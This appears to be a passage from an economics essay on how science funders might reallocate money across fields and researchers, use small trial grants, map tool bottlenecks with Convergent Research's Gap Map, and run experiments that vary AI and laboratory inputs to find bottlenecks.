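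Nearly all of the gain comes from moving money rather than administrative duties. Letting money move between five broad areas, such as medicine and the social sciences, adds little to what funders could gain by dividing it better within each area. Liu and Ma, by contrast, find large gains from moving research between fields. The two findings could both be right, because Bertolotti and colleagues assume that a unit of output brings the same proportional benefits to others in every field, which rules out the main reason Liu and Ma give for favouring some fields. If both are right, a planner should consider who gets the money as well as which field it goes to.

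Funders can't easily identify researchers who get too few resources from their records. Rank, age, sex, household and professors' own descriptions of their work together explain only another 4 to 14 percentage points of the variation in resources. Women get about $10,000 a year less than would be optimal under the model, while people with more grants and publications get somewhat too much. Correcting both biases would be worthwhile, but most of the misallocation would remain.

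Asking applicants how productive they are won't solve the problem either. Professors had little reason to lie in the survey because their answers had no consequences, but applicants would exaggerate if funding depended on their answers.

Small trials are more promising, because they let funders judge teams by results instead of predictions. Suppose 10 of 100 teams are ten times as productive as the others, and a funder can't tell which. It spends a fifth of its budget on equal small grants to all of them, then gives the rest to the half that did best. If that half includes nine of the ten best teams, total output is about 30 percent higher than if the funder had divided everything equally. The trials work only if early results predict later ones, so they suit software and chemistry better than studies that take ten years to produce anything.

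### Mapping and measuring bottlenecks

Funders could also look for missing tools instead of promising people. Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up teams to build scientific tools and datasets, publishes a Gap Map of problems holding back different fields and possible solutions. A planner can use it to find a tool that appears under many headings but that no single field has enough reason to pay for, such as a cheaper way to image brain tissue.

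The Gap Map is more useful to a planner for finding possible bottlenecks than for ranking them. Experts can say that a better microscope would help, but they may not know whether it would help more than an equally expensive set of animal experiments. They also have an incentive to name tools they want for themselves.

Benjamin Jones's proposal to vary the inputs to AI benchmarks could supply some of the missing numbers. Suppose a research project has two equally important steps, and the work on one becomes ten times as good while the other stays the same. The final result should be about 1.8 times as good if σ is 0.5, 3.2 times as good if σ is 1, and 5.5 times as good if the steps are perfect substitutes. These predictions differ enough that even a rough experiment could distinguish between them. Repeating the experiment with the other step would show which one is the bottleneck.

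It is hard to define "ten times as good" for a hypothesis or an experimental design. It is easier to vary the amount of something, such as the number of AI agents, hours of chip time or laboratory tests. Benchmarks such as PaperBench cover computer science, where tests are cheap, so their results might not apply to medicine. The NSF could use its planned test beds to give some teams twice as much AI and others twice as many experiments, then fund more of whichever led to more progress.
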